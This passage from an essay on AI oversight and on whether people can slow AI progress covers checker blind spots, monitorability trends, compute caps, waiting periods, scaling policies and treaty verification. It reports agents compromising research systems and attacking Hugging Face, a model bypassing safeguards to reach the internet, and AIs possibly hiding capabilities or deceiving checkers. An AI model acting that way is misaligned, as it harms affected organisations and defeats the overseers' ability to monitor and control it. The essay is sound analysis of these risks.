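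Comparing the checkers' results would not reveal the blind spot. Suppose one finds 40 flaws and another finds 50, including 20 that the first also found. The first has found 40% of the second's flaws, so if it finds 40% of all flaws, there are about 100. Together they have found 70, so about 30 remain. But the checkers would report the same numbers if there were another 50 flaws that neither could see.

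Using models from different developers should shrink the shared blind spot but probably not remove it, because developers train their models on much of the same text. An older, weaker model may be easier to trust because it is less capable of subtle deception, but the oversight games suggest that it would be a poor checker of a much more capable system. Developers therefore have to choose between a checker that may miss too much and one that may share the system's faults.

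People can avoid some of this problem by asking for evidence. If an AI checker reports a flaw and supplies an input that makes the program fail, anyone can run the program on that input to confirm it. The checker's honesty then hardly matters, just as a proof's author hardly matters when a kernel checks the proof. A report that there are no flaws comes with no such evidence, so people have to judge it by the checker's record.

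Testing a checker on known cases gives it a track record. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, then compared the results with examples that people had found by hand. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because it may miss some cases. But people could recognise the examples they found by hand, so a good score on those examples does little to rule out flaws that neither people nor the monitor would notice.

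### A trend that would show who is gaining

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. AISI has since tracked the conditions that monitoring depends on from one model to the next. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help people catch misbehaving AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

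Better tools might make up for this, and a more direct measurement would show whether they do. At each major release, evaluators could have the new model hide flaws in realistic work during a secure test. Overseers would then have a fixed number of hours to find the flaws, with a limit on false alarms. They would use only tools they already trusted on the release date, because they could not use later tools to check the model at release.

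Evaluators could then compare the share of flaws that overseers catch in each release. A small early drop would be more serious than it looks. If the share fell from 90% to 80%, the odds of catching a flaw would fall from 9:1 to 4:1, a loss of about 140 points on the rating scale used in the oversight games. Losing another 140 points at each of the next two releases would bring the share down to 64% and then 44%. Evaluators would need many flaws to see the first drop clearly. With only 100 flaws, a result of 90% is uncertain by about six percentage points either way, and with 700 the uncertainty is about two.

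Evaluators could also record how long people take to stop a system after the first warning. OpenAI took 22 days, if the June alert counts as the first. Oversight would be improving if overseers caught a steady or rising share of the flaws in each new model and stopped misbehaving systems sooner. It would be falling behind if that share kept shrinking with each release, even if overseers caught more flaws in total because AI was producing more work.

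## Whether people can set the pace of AI improvement

If overseers can't check AI systems as fast as companies build them, people could try to make companies build them more slowly. Companies choose to buy the chips, pay for the electricity and start each training run, and they can stop. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in July 2026, after agents compromised its research systems. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September because an internal model had bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet.

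How fast AI improves is partly a human choice, unlike the speed of biological evolution. But a company that stops its own training doesn't stop its rivals. To set the pace, people would have to slow down every leading developer for long enough to make good use of the time.

### Ways to slow AI down

One proposal is to limit pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that developers agree on common limits. Kaplan explains that developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

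Under a limit on loss, companies could still improve their models in other ways. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Companies under a loss limit would rely more on this stage, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also cheat by training a capable model to have a high loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter "z". It would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would understate its capability.

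Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a waiting period, which would slow the feedback loop between AI and AI research. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

A third method is to cap the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap of 15% of each company's computing power, with independent auditors checking how the company uses its chips. The company in the paper's example starts at 64%. Under Cotra's formula, in which labour and experiments matter equally, cutting the computing power for experiments from 64% to 15% would roughly halve the pace of algorithmic progress. If the AIs doing the company's research also had to run on the capped chips, the pace would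 fall to less than a quarter. But if the company's total computing power tripled every year, 15% of it would be more computing power than today's 64% after about 16 months.

Larsen, Dean and Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has estimated how much time several of these measures would gain.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
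| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 60–90 day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | 1 year |

These are rough forecasts from a model with wide uncertainty. The six-week delay achieves little because research continues during it, and final training runs use only a small part of a company's research computing power. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, also generously assumes that the longer waiting period would apply to every small improvement. If it applied only to large ones, companies could avoid it by improving their models in many small steps.

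Governments could also require developers to get permission. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing and for government power to block the release of dangerous models, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. By November he wanted this power to cover training and internal use too. This matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal test, so a rule covering only releases would not have stopped them.

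### What happens when a company crosses its own threshold

Some AI companies have written thresholds into their own policies. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explains the original reasoning. A company would declare in advance that training a model with certain abilities was unsafe until specific protections were in place. The prospect of having to stop would push the company to build those protections in time.

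In March 2025, Anthropic set one threshold for AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research and another for AI that could dramatically speed up progress, each with required safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally when it adopted *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The policy now has sections on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

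Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, or Anthropic must expect it to be. AI's automation of research must also be a plausible cause.

METR's estimate for Anthropic is too uncertain to show whether progress has passed the twofold threshold. Cotra thinks it has. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Constantin (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, that the company had said weeks earlier that it met the threshold.

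Crossing the threshold did not stop Anthropic's research. The threshold serves as a warning, and the company decides how to respond. On 30 November, Amodei announced that pretraining of the next generation of models would start in January instead of November, or later if alignment and security work had not progressed enough. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work and has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. These steps slow the company in a close race, but it can reverse them at any time.

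### Slowing down, stopping or carrying on

Amodei (2026) wants to slow AI down but not stop it. In September, he warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the whole internet. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes researchers can learn how alignment fails from today's more capable models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

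Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among democracies and then with authoritarian states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turns parts of this plan into proposals for American law, but still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded the same day by proposing limits, adjusted over time, on how intelligent AI systems can become.

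Lifland doubts that a year or two is enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would need an agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. If China refused a deal, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

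MIRI, whose staff expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, wants a binding halt. Its 2025 treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ that Kaplan gives as a ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to let inspectors monitor the chips. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit. The treaty would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer, but people could keep using existing AI.

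Supporters of a binding halt argue that a slower race still ends in superintelligence, which people may get only one chance to align. A company is also least likely to keep a promise to slow down when a rival is about to overtake it. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A treaty could provide assurance that those developers were doing so.

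Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, is more cautious about intervening. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional, he treats the automation of AI research as settled and argues that the debate should be about how it happens. He expects it to happen gradually and almost entirely out of public view. Outsiders might not notice a large acceleration, just as someone standing by a road might not be able to tell a car going 200 miles an hour from one going 300.

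Ball is also unsure how large the acceleration will be. He starts from Amodei's estimate that human researchers let a company get four times as much from the same chips each year, which he writes as a 400% gain. Automated researchers might raise this to 480%, 800% or, in an extreme case, 4,000%. Because of this uncertainty, he favours a targeted policy that would show the public what is happening inside companies. This would also be useful under any of the other plans, since governments need to know how fast AI is improving in order to limit the pace.

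The American government has so far let AI companies set the pace. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the government's review of frontier models was voluntary and its rules unpublished. In September, technology leaders signed a White House accord whose terms Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord promises internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight but is not legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

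### What a slowdown could cost

Amodei expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, about 30 million more people would die if it were delayed by a year. But if the delay lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.4 percentage points, it would save slightly more people than that on average, even without counting future generations. So the delay could be justified if it reduced the risk of extinction even slightly.

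Slowing down might not help people keep control if a less careful developer took the lead. Axios reports that American companies and officials fear losing the lead to China, whose openly available models are catching up. Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways, such as restricting chip sales. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Their argument is good for a delay of months but weak for one of many years, because China could build its own chips in that time.

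A slowdown could also concentrate power. Limits could protect the leading companies by making it harder for new competitors to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the race is dangerous but notes that the company asking everyone to slow down is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questions whether the industry should regulate itself. If governments made the decision instead, an agency that could block any training run would have great power over who gets advanced AI. Courts could limit that power, and so could the agency's rules if they were public.

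### Why a halt is hard to verify

Each side would want proof that the others had stopped. According to Fortune (2026), AI companies want neutral, government-backed checks for this reason.

AI chips are the easiest part of AI development to check. Large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Arms control has worked well for objects that inspectors can count. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch the gates of missile factories. The Soviet Union also joined a 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years. Inspectors can count chips as they counted missiles, but a better training algorithm is even easier to hide than a biological weapons laboratory.

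Counting chips also doesn't show how they are used, since the same data centre can serve customers in the morning and train a new model at night. Inspectors would need to see what a company runs on its chips, which could reveal valuable secrets. Anthropic kept most of METR's best evidence out of the public report to protect such secrets.

Better algorithms could make the problem worse by reducing the number of chips that secret training needs. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 H100s three months. The table shows how many H100s would get the same result in three months as algorithms improved. Algorithmic efficiency used to triple each year. If progress is now twice as fast, efficiency rises ninefold each year.

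| Time from now | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 32,000 chips | 32,000 chips |
| 1 year | 11,000 | 3,600 |
| 2 years | 3,600 | 400 |
| 3 years | 1,200 | 44 |

The number of chips a secret project needs might not fall this fast, because some better algorithms work only with a lot of computing power. But newer chips are faster than the H100, so the project could need fewer of them. A ban on research, as in MIRI's treaty, would slow the fall, though small experiments would be much harder for inspectors to detect than large data centres.

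Kaplan's figure for Anthropic's models has worried some supporters of an agreement. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that one plan for an international slowdown assumes inspectors will monitor every group of chips large enough to use the latest algorithms. If frontier models need less computing power than planners thought, dangerous training could happen in smaller, unmonitored data centres. Another user replied that Kaplan's figure covers most of Anthropic's 2026 models and that the most capable ones may have used more.

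Cheating also brings a bigger advantage when AI improves faster. Suppose two countries with equally capable AI agree to stop, and one secretly continues. If its AI doubles in ability every four months, it will be 1.4 times as capable as the other country's if inspectors catch it after two months, and 8 times as capable if they take a year. If its AI doubles every two months, those figures rise to 2 times and 64 times. Inspectors have to find a serious project before its lead becomes decisive, though they don't have to find every forbidden experiment.

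### Whether people's power to slow AI is shrinking

Because the number of chips needed is falling, a treaty that could work in 2027 might fail in 2030. MIRI warns in its proposal that better AI or new ways of building it could make the treaty less effective. Developers who publish a model's weights also can't take them back, so a late agreement would have to deal with copies all over the world.

A slowdown could also become more expensive. About 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios, so a halt could wipe out a lot of people's savings. Companies and governments also rely on AI for more of their work each year, but they could keep their existing systems if training stopped. Their dependence makes it much harder to switch off those systems than to stop building better ones, which is a reason to slow down before people need to switch anything off.

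Automation could make AI research easier to limit in one way. Human researchers can keep thinking of better algorithms during a ban on training, but AI researchers need chips to think, so as AI does more of the research, a limit on computing power would affect ideas as well as experiments. AI might also help with verification. If both sides trusted it, an AI inspector could read a company's secret records and report only whether the company had broken the rules.

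These advantages would help only if people still wanted to use their power and knew when to use it. Once AI does most of the research, fewer people will be able to judge whether a pause has lasted long enough. An AI system trying to avoid limits might also hide its capabilities. Lotz says some Anthropic employees already expect people to hand authority to superintelligent systems safely, though Amodei rejects the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

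### Events that would show whether people control the pace

Anthropic plans to start its delayed pretraining run in January 2027. If it postponed the run again because its safety work had fallen short, that would be better evidence of control than the first delay, which it planned in advance. The evidence would be stronger still if other leading companies adopted the same waiting period and outside evaluators confirmed that they kept to it. If a company abandoned its waiting period as soon as a rival pulled ahead, that would suggest competition was still setting the pace.

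The White House is considering whether to make the September accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). A law would be stronger evidence that people can set the pace of AI improvement once a government had used it to stop a training run that a company wanted to continue. The clearest sign that countries can set the pace together would be American and Chinese inspectors checking how chips are used in each other's data centres. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but does not let them verify a slowdown.

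AI progress itself would also have to slow, which METR could check by repeating its measurement at Anthropic and extending it to other developers. If companies announced delays and waiting periods but their models kept improving twice as fast as before, only their schedules would have changed. If progress slowed at every leading developer for a year while they still had the chips and money to go faster, that would show people can set the pace.
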